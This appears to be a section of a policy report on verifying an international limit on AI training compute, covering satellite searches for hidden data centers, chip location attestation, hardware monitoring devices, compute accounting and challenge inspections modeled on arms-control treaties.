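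Access to a host country's airspace and utility records gives inspectors only limited help in finding small data centers. Satellites can photograph a site without the host's consent. Drones and aircraft provide finer detail and side views, but the host can close its airspace, and they still show only the outside of a building. Utility records show what the building consumes, if the utility cooperates. All three methods become less useful over the same range of sizes, because a small cluster looks like an ordinary business from the air and on the electricity bill. Ground sensors can detect vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions, but only from close to the building, so they can confirm a suspicion about one site but are impractical for searching a whole country.

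Koopmanschap and Barten recommend combining methods, arguing that satellite images and power records are independent. If a country has 200,000 large buildings and an image classifier wrongly flags one in 200 of them, there will be 1,000 false alarms. If power records clear nine tenths of these, 100 buildings remain. In practice the second check would probably clear fewer, because a building wrongly flagged by one check is more likely to be wrongly flagged by the other. A cryptocurrency mine, for example, has both the fans and the steady power load of a data center.

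The number of candidates also determines whether inspectors with the right of access could visit them all. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably an undercount. Twenty teams that each visited two a week would finish in less than a year. The same estimate gives 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 MW, which would take those teams about 5 to 15 years. These figures exclude buildings that nobody has labeled as data centers.

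All these estimates assume that the owner isn't trying to hide the site, but a covert project would. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that active concealment could hide sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think a site of 100,000 would be difficult to hide. They describe this part of their analysis as under-investigated and very uncertain. A satellite search that finds nothing therefore shows that there are probably no large undisguised sites, but it is much weaker evidence against disguised ones.

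How much small hidden sites matter depends on the ceiling. If breaking it takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a site small enough to escape an ordinary satellite search needs more than four years, so the verifier has that long to find it by other means. But even a hundred H100s would exceed the 10^24 FLOP limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty in less than ten months, so satellites can do very little to enforce that limit.

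### What public searches have found and missed

Epoch AI runs the most detailed public search. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* announced a catalog of 13 large American sites, which had grown to 99 sites by late November 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the catalog covered 45 percent of the world's AI computing on November 6, three times the share that Koopmanschap and Barten used. The 90 percent range runs from 30 to 78 percent, so the search may have missed as much as 70 percent of that computing.

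These results come from companies that mostly weren't hiding. Epoch AI usually starts with news, company announcements, social media or existing databases, then uses satellite images and permits to find the exact site and measure it. For example, after reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers searched images of the county for cleared land and recognized buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. They have also found sites by accident, as when a search for one of Meta's data centers in Ohio turned up others belonging to Amazon and Microsoft. Analysts looking for a covert project would have no announcement to narrow the search, so they would have to search a whole country.

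Once Epoch AI has found a site, its estimates are fairly accurate. At one Google building in Omaha, it counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each and calculated 210.5 MW of cooling capacity, almost exactly what a permit stated. In other checks, its estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of the reference value. The main risk is misidentifying the equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the researchers first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got an impossible 1,500 MW.

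Epoch AI says it tends to miss sites too obscure for anyone to have mentioned. It is also less likely to learn about data centers below 100 MW, which make the news less often but together may hold a lot of computing. Koopmanschap and Barten's threshold is much lower, at 10 MW, because it describes which sites can be identified in a satellite image, not which ones Epoch AI hears about. Amazon's standard buildings are also easy to miss because they hold tens of thousands of AI chips without obvious cooling fans outside, although Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as chips use more power. Images also don't show who is using the chips, which AI companies often rent under secret contracts.

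Coverage of China is especially thin. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a map built on Epoch AI's data, notes that only three of the 86 sites then in the catalog were Chinese, and attributes this to the limits of open sources. Still, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* records that Epoch AI published an analysis in November of a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia, with an estimated 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the largest AI data center known. Outsiders can therefore study a Chinese site of that size, roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents, at least when they know where it is.

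The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* mentions a similar search by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which sells its results to companies. A verifier could compare two independent lists to estimate how many sites are on neither. If one team finds 100 sites, a second finds 80, and 60 are on both lists, then the second team found 60 percent of the first team's sites. Its 80 sites are therefore probably about 60 percent of all sites, which gives a total of about 133. Together the teams have found 120, so they have missed about 13. This method works only if all sites are about equally easy to find. Well-hidden sites would probably be missing from both lists, so the true number missed would be higher.

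### Underwater, underground and disguised sites

Several companies have put computers on the seabed, where the water cools them. Baker and colleagues warn that such a site would be hard to find with the usual search methods. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state could in principle train a frontier model there in secret, but that this would be much harder than using an underground site or one disguised as an ordinary industrial building.

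Microsoft's largest test used a single steel capsule with 864 servers, 240 kilowatts of power, and no AI chips of the kind used for frontier training. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would need roughly 75 to 100 much more powerful capsules. Teague and colleagues think that a state could supply the power and easily handle the cooling, but that maintenance would be a severe problem. When Meta trained one of its Llama 3 models on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Many common faults need someone to unplug a part or clean a cable.

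The best time to find an underwater site is while someone is building it. Making the capsules takes similar skills to building full-sized submarines, which only about 14 to 17 countries can do, and satellites can watch their shipyards. About 60 ships lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can lay the heavy power cables that such a site needs. These ships normally broadcast their positions, and radar satellites can spot one that has stopped doing so. Neither check needs the host state's permission. But if the owner laid the cable before the agreement began, the verifier would have to rely on old records or on noticing ships that return to repair it.

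A finished underwater site is harder to detect. Teague and colleagues expect its heat to be undetectable at the surface except in shallow or calm water. Its transformers would hum at a steady pitch, which an underwater microphone might pick up from 5 to 20 kilometers away. The microphone would usually have to be in the host's territorial waters, which extend about 22 kilometers from the coast. Ships, pumping stations and wind farms hum at the same pitch, and by the study's rough figures a single offshore wind turbine is louder than the whole cluster. To confirm a suspicion, the verifier would probably need to send a sonar vehicle over the seabed, and the agreement would have to allow that explicitly.

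Hidden data centers are much easier to maintain on land than underwater, and building them there attracts less attention. Teague and colleagues note that underground and disguised sites may be easier to detect than underwater ones after construction, but think that the greater difficulty of hiding the building work at sea outweighs this. They did not measure how detectable land sites are, but their judgment suggests that a verifier with a limited budget should spend most of it on land.

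Governments already have sensors designed to detect tunneling, but Scher and Thiergart point out that these may not distinguish a data center from other underground construction. An underground cluster must still shed heat, so analysts can look for cooling equipment, vents or warm water that a mine or bunker would not normally have. If a building is disguised as a factory, they can compare its power use and cooling with the supposed business's needs and sales. A hidden room in a declared data center is harder to detect from outside, because its power use and heat can be attributed to the declared chips. Baker and colleagues propose checking that new data centers contain no such rooms.

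This kind of search works less well when training is spread over many small sites, because no single site needs to be large enough to stand out. Partly for this reason, Scher and Thiergart recommend that a verifier monitor data centers but rely more on tracking chips. They add that more than 80 percent of data center electricity was used for work other than AI when they wrote, so a search for data centers mostly finds buildings irrelevant to the agreement. But tracking chips from the factory cannot locate those that disappeared before tracking began, so the verifier still has to search for the buildings that hold them.

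## Checking what declared chips are used for

Most of the world's AI chips will be in buildings that the verifier knows about. Inspectors can count them, but counting doesn't show what the chips are computing. A hall of chips running a model for customers looks much the same as one training a forbidden model, and the owner can switch between the two by loading different software.

The owner could hand over its code, data and weights for inspection, but few companies or governments would agree to that when the verifier may be a rival. Engineers have therefore proposed hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features in a chip, or devices attached to it, that report or limit where the chip operates and what it does. Many of them rely on attestation, in which a device signs a statement about itself with a secret number, called a private key, so that others can check which device made the statement.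 The verifier has to trust these reports, and the owner has to trust that the mechanism isn't being used to steal its secrets.

### Confirming a chip's location

Location is the simplest thing for a chip to attest. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a common method, in which a "landmark" server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, the chip returns a signed reply, and the server measures the delay. Nothing travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is near the server.

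If the reply arrives within 1 millisecond, the chip is at most 150 km from the server, because light travels about 300 km in that time and the signal had to go both ways. Light is about a third slower in optical fiber, so the limit falls to about 100 km if the signal stayed in fiber all the way. A cheater could use a faster radio link, so a careful verifier would rely on the 150 km limit. Both limits assume that the server's position and clock are right and that the chip itself signed the reply. The true distance is usually shorter, because the chip needs time to sign and cables rarely run straight. An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but not closer.

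A limit of 150 km is enough to show that a chip in Malaysia has not gone to Shanghai, but not to distinguish Singapore from the data centers just across the border in Malaysia. It also doesn't show what the chip is doing.

Scher and Thiergart identify the private key as the main weakness. Someone who extracted it could copy it to a cheap computer near the landmark server and have that computer reply in place of a chip on another continent. A chip that doesn't reply is also a problem, since it may be broken, in storage or in a secret data center. The parties would have to agree how long a chip can go without replying before inspectors look for it.

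Location checks are closer to routine use than any other method in this section. Transformer reports that companies already use them commercially and that researchers have demonstrated them on H100s. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, Nvidia's tool, Fleet Intelligence, covers more than 100,000 of its data center chips. That is on the order of 1 percent of the world's stock.

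### The dispute over tracking

American lawmakers want location checks to stop chip smuggling to China. Their main proposal is the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025. A committee voted 42–0 for the House version on March 26, 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*).

Accounts of the bill differ on how much it requires. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* reports that the committee's version doesn't force companies to install tracking technology or remote shutdown, and that it accepts some existing business practices as security measures. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, which relays a press release from the House's China committee, emphasizes mandatory location verification. Both can be true if companies must verify location but may choose how. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip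 Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company attestations and location pings as the options in the draft.

PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act* summarizes a stricter version, which would require built-in location verification on exported chips, starting within 180 days. The Commerce Department would also study tamper prevention and "workload verification" (checks on what a chip is computing), and could require them later. Requiring workload verification would extend the law from tracking chips to monitoring their use, which is necessary for verifying a capability ceiling.

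The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. The Senate had included it in its version of the annual defense bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quotes the head of an advocacy group who saw up to a 65 percent chance that at least a couple of the pending chip measures would pass.

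Nvidia resisted tighter controls for years. In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that on December 3, 2026, Huang told senators he believed computers containing Nvidia's chips were being smuggled into China. Three days earlier, the company had announced that it would require some overseas cloud providers to use Fleet Intelligence and would check customers' sites after delivery. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* calls the company's new openness to export limits a notable shift.

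The industry has disagreed about whether tracking would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's staff privately told him they could do it, though they put nothing in writing and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. Fleet Intelligence is better evidence than either statement, but it has mostly run at willing customers' sites, which is a much easier test than running where a government is trying to deceive it.

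Another objection is that built-in location checks could give attackers a way into the systems that use the chips, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues. Supporters at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund argue that location pings protect privacy and would let the United States approve more exports because it could tell where the chips went. The danger depends a good deal on the feature. An attacker could do much less with a chip that can only sign a reply than with one that accepts a shutdown command.

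China objects to tracking as a threat to its security. In July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking and remote shutdown functions in the H20 chip. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or "kill switches". China has an obvious reason to object to the American bill, because it would have an American company report on foreign customers to the American government. A ceiling would need a mechanism that both governments had examined and that applied to both countries' chips.

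### Records that the chip signs

A verifier could learn what a chip is doing by having the chip keep a record. This requires secure boot, a feature that makes a chip run only approved system software. That software could keep a signed log of the chip's jobs. Baker and colleagues call the signed entries workload certificates. A certificate might record that a certain model was trained with certain code and data, or that it produced a certain answer. The verifier can rule out forbidden work only if the software logs every job and the owner can't delete entries or switch off the logging.

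A related feature, confidential computing, lets two parties run an agreed program on their private data and see only the result. A verifier could use it to test an owner's model without holding the weights. Nvidia, Google, Huawei and Graphcore have built or announced versions of it.

These features give the most detailed view of a chip's work, but the verifier has to trust the chip, including its design, its manufacture and its key. Baker and colleagues think current chips aren't secure enough to trust in this way. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. In 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in the confidential computing and related security features of Intel and AMD. A software update can fix some flaws, but removing a flaw in the silicon requires replacing the chip. By Baker and colleagues' figures, replacing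 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion.

Inspectors also can't easily check a chip that the other side designed. Harack notes that nobody can verify the entire structure of a finished advanced chip, except perhaps by methods that destroy it. American inspectors would therefore hesitate to rely on a Huawei chip's data about its Chinese owner, and Chinese inspectors would have the same difficulty with Nvidia chips.

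Some designs would have the chip count its own operations. H100s already contain counters that do this, but Ansari considers them weak evidence against a cheater because they are debugging tools that ordinary system software can reach. One proposal would spread 10,000 small security blocks across each chip, and each block would stop authorizing work when a licensed allowance ran out. The blocks would take up less than 1 percent of an H100, but nobody has published a working prototype.

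Such licenses could also help against hidden data centers. If every chip slowed down unless it regularly received a new license, stolen chips would soon become useless. But whoever issued the licenses could disable another country's computers. Baker and colleagues suggest a milder version in which the owner issues its own licenses from a few chips that the verifier watches, so the verifier would learn of every license but could not refuse one.

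### Devices outside the chip

Separate devices avoid some of these problems, because engineers can keep them simple and attach them to existing chips. A network tap records data as it passes between servers. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, sets out how rivals could use taps without exposing the data:

1. The tap computes a short fingerprint, or hash, of each piece of traffic and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The owner stores the traffic itself.
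2. The verifier later picks some of the hashes at random, and the owner has to produce the matching traffic. Any alteration would change the hash.
3. A computer with no outside connection examines the traffic and releases only an answer that both sides agreed on beforehand, such as whether an approved model did the work.

The verifier has to trust the taps and be sure that no cable bypasses them, so people or cameras must guard the wiring. According to the draft, existing parts should be enough to build the system, and the target is for it to cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 percent.

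Taps between servers can't capture traffic between chips inside the same server. Baker and colleagues write that capturing all the traffic would require manufacturers to redesign networking parts that are proprietary or share a package with the AI chip. Taps are also of little use on encrypted traffic unless the owner shares the key.

Sensors need less access. They can measure a chip's power draw, temperature or electromagnetic emissions, and the verifier only has to trust the sensor and its installation. Ansari cites software that used measurements such as power use and network traffic to recognize AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model. The data centers' owners cooperated, and nobody has systematically tested the software on owners who disguise their work. Scher and Thiergart expect that classifying work from power use alone would be difficult against a state. It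 might become feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code to learn what each kind of honest work looks like.

A more ambitious device is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. A separate "guarantee processor" sits between the AI chip and the rest of the computer, and a tamper-resistant enclosure surrounds the chip and the processor. The processor can count operations, compare the chip's memory with the owner's declared job, and control which other chips the AI chip communicates with. In some designs, the enclosure destroys the chip if someone tries to open it. The verifier must trust the enclosure and a small processor, possibly one with a published design, instead of the whole AI chip. But a single flaw in that processor could defeat the system, and Ansari found no published answer to how much the device would slow the chip down.

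A simpler measure is to limit the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The slow links can carry text to and from customers, but not the much larger updates that groups would have to exchange to train a model together. One group is far too small for the example's forbidden run, although it could still exceed the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP within a year. The slow links also don't stop anyone from *running* a forbidden model, because they are designed to allow inference, so inspectors would still have to confirm which model each group was running and what that model could do.

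### Re-running a sample of the work

If the verifier has a log of what the chips did, it can repeat part of the work and compare the results. This requires a trusted cluster, a small set of computers that both sides secure. Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier supply and operate the machines, while the owner controls the surrounding room and everything that leaves it. The owner can search people at the door and shield the room against radio signals. Harack proposes a larger version, a neutral data center that the parties build and guard together.

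The owner first commits to the log by sending the verifier a hash of it. The verifier then chooses segments at random, and the trusted cluster re-runs them from the same starting point with the same code and data. The calculation is the same as for spot checks of the chip registry. If a fraction f of the segments is false, the chance that k random re-runs include at least one false segment is

1 − (1 − f)^k.

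With f at 1 percent and k at 300, this is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent.

The formula assumes that the owner can't predict which segments the verifier will choose, that the log has far more than 300 segments, and that every false segment fails when the cluster re-runs it. The last assumption is the weakest. AI chips don't always give the same result twice, because they may add numbers in a different order and round them differently, so the verifier has to accept small differences. Baker and colleagues also warn that an owner might forge a training history that it never computed, and that catching this would take further tests. If re-runs expose only half of the false segments they check, the chance of catching the owner with 300 re-runs falls to 78 percent, and the verifier needs about 600 to bring it back to 95 percent.

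The number of re-runs needed doesn't depend on the size of the log, so checking a large cluster can take little compute. Suppose 20,000 chips train a model and each segment is a ten-second step. Re-running 300 steps takes about 17,000 chip-hours, or about a week on a trusted cluster of 100 similar chips, if they can hold the model and run it as efficiently.

Smaller frauds are harder to catch. If only 0.1 percent of segments are false, re-running 300 of them has just a 26 percent chance of finding a false one. But if a slow covert project continues the fraud for a year and the verifier re-runs a new sample of 300 segments every month, the chance of finding at least one rises to 97 percent.

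### Making the hours add up

Re-running can test only what is in the log. An owner could log nothing but honest work and leave the forbidden job out. To detect this, the verifier uses compute accounting, which compares the verified work with what the cluster could have done:

measured capacity − verified work = unexplained capacity.

If the verified jobs account for all of the chips' capacity, there was no room for a secret job. Baker and colleagues list three signs of one: declared jobs seem unnecessarily slow, the chips use more power than those jobs need, or their detailed physical signals don't match the declared work.

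The calculation is uncertain because the verifier doesn't know exactly how efficiently the chips ran. At the 40 percent of peak speed assumed earlier, 20,000 H100s perform about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. If the verified jobs add up to a tenth less than that, the software may have run at 36 percent of peak, or a tenth of the chips may have been doing something else, and a dishonest owner would claim the former. If the verifier accepts any efficiency between 35 and 45 percent, an owner that can reach 45 percent could claim 35 and secretly use 22 percent of its chip-hours for other work. The verifier can narrow that range by running the declared code on its trusted cluster and measuring how fast it runs.

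Owners also run non-AI jobs on these chips, which adds uncertainty. The verifier could re-run samples of those jobs too, but some may be secret or hard to repeat. If non-AI jobs that the verifier can't check take up 15 percent of the chip-hours, the unexplained share rises from 10 to 25 percent. The parties might require owners to run non-AI jobs on separate machines.

How much this matters depends on the size of the cluster. A quarter of a 20,000-chip cluster would take eight years to complete the example's forbidden run. At a site with a million H100-equivalents, such as the one in Abilene, even a tenth would take only five months. The verifier should therefore set its tolerance as a number of chips, not a percentage. It should also add up the unexplained capacity across sites, because an owner could combine them. Harack makes the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will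 be able to train across distant data centers with little loss of efficiency.

More sensors would reduce the error, but one per chip would mean making and installing millions. One per rack would be cheaper but less precise. Baker and colleagues conclude that external devices suit agreements under which a small amount of undeclared computing is tolerable.

### When the owner attacks the hardware

A common objection is that a state can defeat any device in its own possession. It has time, laboratories and the legal power to keep everyone else out. It can also build a copy of the monitoring system and practice on it in secret until an attack works.

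The usual reply is to avoid relying on the owner's hardware alone. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes several simple devices from different supply chains that compute the same hashes and check each other. Each side trusts only the processors it made. Seals help show whether someone has opened a device, but the draft doesn't rely on seals alone to stop a capable state. It adds cameras, random inspections and possibly guards from both sides, so that nobody can work on the equipment unobserved.

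The owner needs protection as well, because a monitoring device could contain a hidden transmitter. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree on one simple design, that the owner scan the devices and take some apart, and that no device connect to the internet.

Ansari argues that these measures need only reveal tampering, not make it impossible, which is the standard that nuclear inspectors work to. To cheat in secret, someone must defeat every layer at once and also make the devices produce believable records, because missing records would raise an alarm. The draft describes such a cheater as deterred when the probability of detection, multiplied by the loss from being caught, exceeds the expected gain. This condition is hard to meet for a ceiling on AI capability, because some governments may expect cheating to give them a decisive advantage.

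A check can fail even when no one is cheating. For example, a cosmic ray can flip a bit in memory and cause a hash mismatch. The agreement will soon collapse if inspectors treat every fault as a violation, but excusing every fault would let a cheater pass off a failed attack as a malfunction. The draft recommends testing the system beforehand to learn how often equipment fails when no one is cheating, and agreeing on steps for investigating each fault.

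### How ready the tools are

Baker and colleagues, Harack, and Ansari all think this kind of verification is possible but not ready. Their timelines differ partly because they ask different questions. Baker and colleagues ask whether a method would withstand a determined state, Harack asks what a serious effort could achieve, and Ansari rates how far engineers have publicly developed each device.

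| Method | Baker and colleagues | Harack | Ansari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features in the chip | Exist, but probably hackable; may need new chips | Existing ones could spread quickly; new ones need several years | Operation counters need research and development |
| Taps, sensors and other external devices | Can fit existing chips, but have unsolved technical problems | Perhaps only months to build and install; cost at scale unknown | Power meters ready for coarse detection; FlexHEG needs research and development |
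| Re-running work on a trusted cluster | Needs better tests for forgeries, and the clusters themselves | Needs a plan for a secure neutral data center | Proof of training is among the least mature methods |
| Verifying rules on data centers as a whole | Several layers possible after substantial progress | Not today, but yes after five years of serious effort | The methods a treaty needs most are the least mature |

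The largest disagreement is about how soon the hardware could be ready. Harack thinks external devices could take as little as several months of focused work. Scher and Thiergart expect one version of FlexHEG to take up to two years to design and test before installation. For counters and similar features on the chip itself, Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then another four years for enough of the new chips to enter use. A ceiling that relied on new chips might therefore have to wait five and a half to eight years, while one that relied on external devices could start sooner but would have wider margins of error.

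Pilots so far have tested parts of the system with willing participants. The UK's AI Security Institute used confidential computing to run safety tests with the AI company Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined without exposing either side's secrets. Developers have also released open-source software for a limited form of workload certificate. Neither project had to withstand a cheating owner with a government's resources.

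If states agreed on a ceiling before the verification technology was ready, they would have to start with existing tools. Cloud companies already keep billing records that show who used which chips and for how long, and data centers meter their electricity. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often make up for missing technology, so inspectors who could enter a data center, examine its wiring and leave cameras behind would depend less on the chips for verification.

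## Inspecting suspect sites and military programs

Cameras and meters only work where an owner has let someone install them. If satellite images or an informant point to an undeclared building, or an owner can't explain a gap in its records, the verifier has to send people inside. The closest model is the challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has banned chemical weapons since 1997. A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to a site that one party suspects, run by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

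The Chemical Weapons Convention's article *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* lets any member demand an inspection of any place under another member's control, including undeclared sites and military bases. The inspected state has no right to refuse.

### From suspicion to report

Suppose the parties to a ceiling had copied these rules, and one of them suspected the disused factory in the earlier example, where a covert project runs 20,000 H100-equivalents. That state would file a request with a map of the site and the evidence for its concern. The treaty's equivalent of the OPCW's Executive Council would then have 12 hours to stop the inspection if it considered the request frivolous, abusive or outside the treaty. Stopping it would take the votes of three quarters of the council's members, or 31 of 41, and neither the accuser nor the accused could take part. Otherwise, the inspection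 would go ahead.

*Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, an annex to the Chemical Weapons Convention, sets the deadlines. The table gives the slowest timetable the rules allow for an undeclared site, assuming the inspectors arrive in the country 12 hours after the host learns which site they want to see.

| Hours after the host learns the site | What must have happened by then |
|---|---|
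| 12 | Inspectors arrive in the country |
| 24 | The host starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 48 | Inspectors reach the perimeter and watch the exits themselves |
| 120 | Inspectors get inside |
| 204 | The inspection ends, unless the host agrees to extend it |

Most of the delay between hours 48 and 120 allows for a dispute about the perimeter. The host may propose a wider perimeter than the accuser drew, and if the two sides can't agree within 72 hours, the host's perimeter stands. Meanwhile, the inspectors can work in a 50-meter-wide strip outside it, taking air and soil samples and pointing instruments inward. At a suspected data center, they could measure the heat and noise of the cooling equipment.

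The inspectors submit a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to their office. The host sees a draft of the final report within 20 days and can ask the inspectors to remove secrets unrelated to the treaty. The report must describe how much access and cooperation the host gave, so any obstruction is recorded even if the inspectors find nothing. The Executive Council then considers whether a violation occurred and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection.

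This timetable is far too slow for AI. Chemical inspectors can tolerate some delay because traces of chemical agents can remain in soil and on surfaces for a long time. A deleted model leaves no such residue, and a violator can shred the drives that held it. Someone could also carry the weights of a very large model out of the site on a drive the size of a paperback, because the rules exempt people and private cars leaving the site from any search.

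The chips are harder to remove, but a day may be enough. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, so the servers holding 20,000 chips weigh roughly 325 tonnes, or about 15 truckloads. If two workers can disconnect and pull out a server in half an hour, fifty pairs could empty the building in 25 hours, and the host doesn't have to start recording vehicles until hour 24.

The workers couldn't remove 26 megawatts of electrical supply and cooling in that time, so inspectors would find an empty hall that had obviously held something. The agreement should make the unregistered facility itself a violation, as Scher and colleagues' draft treaty does for clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. Inspectors could then report a violation without proving what the chips had computed. The agreement could also require the host to let satellites and drones watch the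 exits from the moment it receives the request.

### Managed access

Few governments would open a military site without conditions. Under managed access, the host must let inspectors in but may protect secrets unrelated to the treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows the host to remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, limit inspectors to a certain number of buildings of their choice, and in exceptional cases admit only one inspector to a room. The host can also restrict chemical analysis to whether a listed substance is present. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has hidden does not violate the treaty, such as by partly lifting a cover or letting an inspector look in from the doorway.

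Some of these protections would make an AI inspection pointless because they let the host hide its computers. A chemical plant's computers are unrelated to the treaty, but inspectors checking a ceiling on AI would need to see them. An AI agreement would need its own list of what the host may hide. It might always let inspectors count chips, read serial numbers and follow power and network cables, while letting the host cover screens and documents and withhold the machines' contents until both sides agreed on how to test them.

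British officials practiced managed access at their own government's facilities. Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, reports that they concluded a host can offer some form of access to any building, however sensitive. They also found that hosts who seemed too helpful made the inspectors suspicious. Similar trials in several countries used teams of about ten people, but a large site would need more. In a fictional case used at an expert workshop, the OPCW needed 30 inspectors for a 700-acre chemical complex, but the only two airlines flying there could seat ten of them per flight.

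Nuclear inspectors have a narrower right of access, but they can arrive sooner. Under the Additional Protocol, the IAEA normally gives 24 hours' notice, and as little as two hours for a building on a site where its inspectors are already working. It can take swabs to look for microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium. At a place the state hasn't declared, the protocol allows only environmental sampling, and a state that can't give access may offer sampling nearby or another way to settle the question. The agency also has a separate, broader power, the special inspection. When it invoked this power against North Korea in 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

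Delays in granting access can weaken an inspection, as they did at Iran's military site at Parchin. In early 2012 the IAEA asked to visit a building there where it suspected past work on nuclear explosives. Iran agreed in 2015, on terms that had Iranian technicians take the samples while the agency monitored them. By then Iran had renovated the building and reworked the ground around it, and the agency reported that this had seriously weakened its ability to verify what had happened there. The samples still contained two particles of processed uranium, too little to settle the matter. Inspectors looking for a deleted AI model could expect to find even less.

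### Why nobody has asked for a challenge inspection

The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) states that no member has requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect. Yet by 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the treaty, and Cuba had accused the United States of violating it at Guantanamo Bay. Tucker suggests that accusers hold back because a request is a hostile political act, may expose the intelligence source behind it, and may lead the accused to retaliate by demanding an inspection of the accuser.

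Syria was the most serious test. It joined in 2013 and declared a weapons program that appeared to be gone by 2016, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. Investigators later showed that Syria had used chemical weapons several times since 2014. The Executive Council had created an easier procedure for Syria, under which any member could name another suspect site and the Council could not block the visit, but no member used that either. Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, writes that members seem to have feared the political risks, and that a botched inspection could have damaged the procedure. Trapp helped negotiate the treaty as a technical adviser and then worked at the OPCW for 13 years.

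The OPCW relied on missions that the Syrian government had agreed to. These got inspectors into the country but depended on what Syria and later Russia would support, which left them open to charges of bias. The inspectors learned much more after the government fell in December 2024, the kind of change that the verifier of an AI ceiling can't plan on. OPCW (2026) reports that since March 2025 inspectors have visited 20 locations, at least two of which Syria may have been obliged to declare, and that the new authorities handed over more than 50,000 pages of documents. According to SpaceWar, searches in 2026 also found chemicals and equipment.

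Accusers have kept choosing other tools. The United States imposed sanctions on Sudan over the alleged use of chemical weapons, and Sudan responded with an inquiry by its own national committee, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use*. In March 2026, France joined a request for clarification, a milder procedure that gives the accused ten days to answer. France was still pursuing the matter in May, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026).

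Disuse also affects how well states and inspectors are prepared. In 2025, 51 of the OPCW's 193 members had not designated an airport or border crossing where inspectors could enter, and 107 had provided no information about the radio frequencies inspectors could use. Most inspectors also have to leave after seven years, although the OPCW can now rehire some.

Inspections that require no accusation have a much better record. New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, let each side make up to 18 inspections a year without alleging a violation, and the two countries carried out more than 300 before the pandemic interrupted them in 2020. Those inspections were of declared bases, which is easier to accept than a search of any building in the country. Still, a ceiling agreement could give each party an annual quota of visits to undeclared sites, so that requesting one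 would be routine. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) proposes depoliticizing searches another way, by having an international judge, appointed with the host's consent, approve a warrant. The judge would want evidence, though, so the accuser might still have to reveal its sources.

### Three inspections or seven

A quota raises the question of how many visits are enough. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws on the nuclear test ban talks of early 1963, when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Seismometers couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the site, and each visit was also an opportunity to spy. The two sides also had other differences, and the treaty they signed later that year left underground tests legal.

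Science could do little to settle the number of inspections, as an invented example shows. Suppose a country has 60 unexplained tremors a year, five of which are secret tests. Inspecting three tremors at random gives a 23 percent chance of reaching at least one test, and inspecting seven gives a 47 percent chance. No seismologist could prove that 47 percent was enough and 23 percent was not. Daley likewise considers the real numbers political judgments about how much doubt each government should accept.

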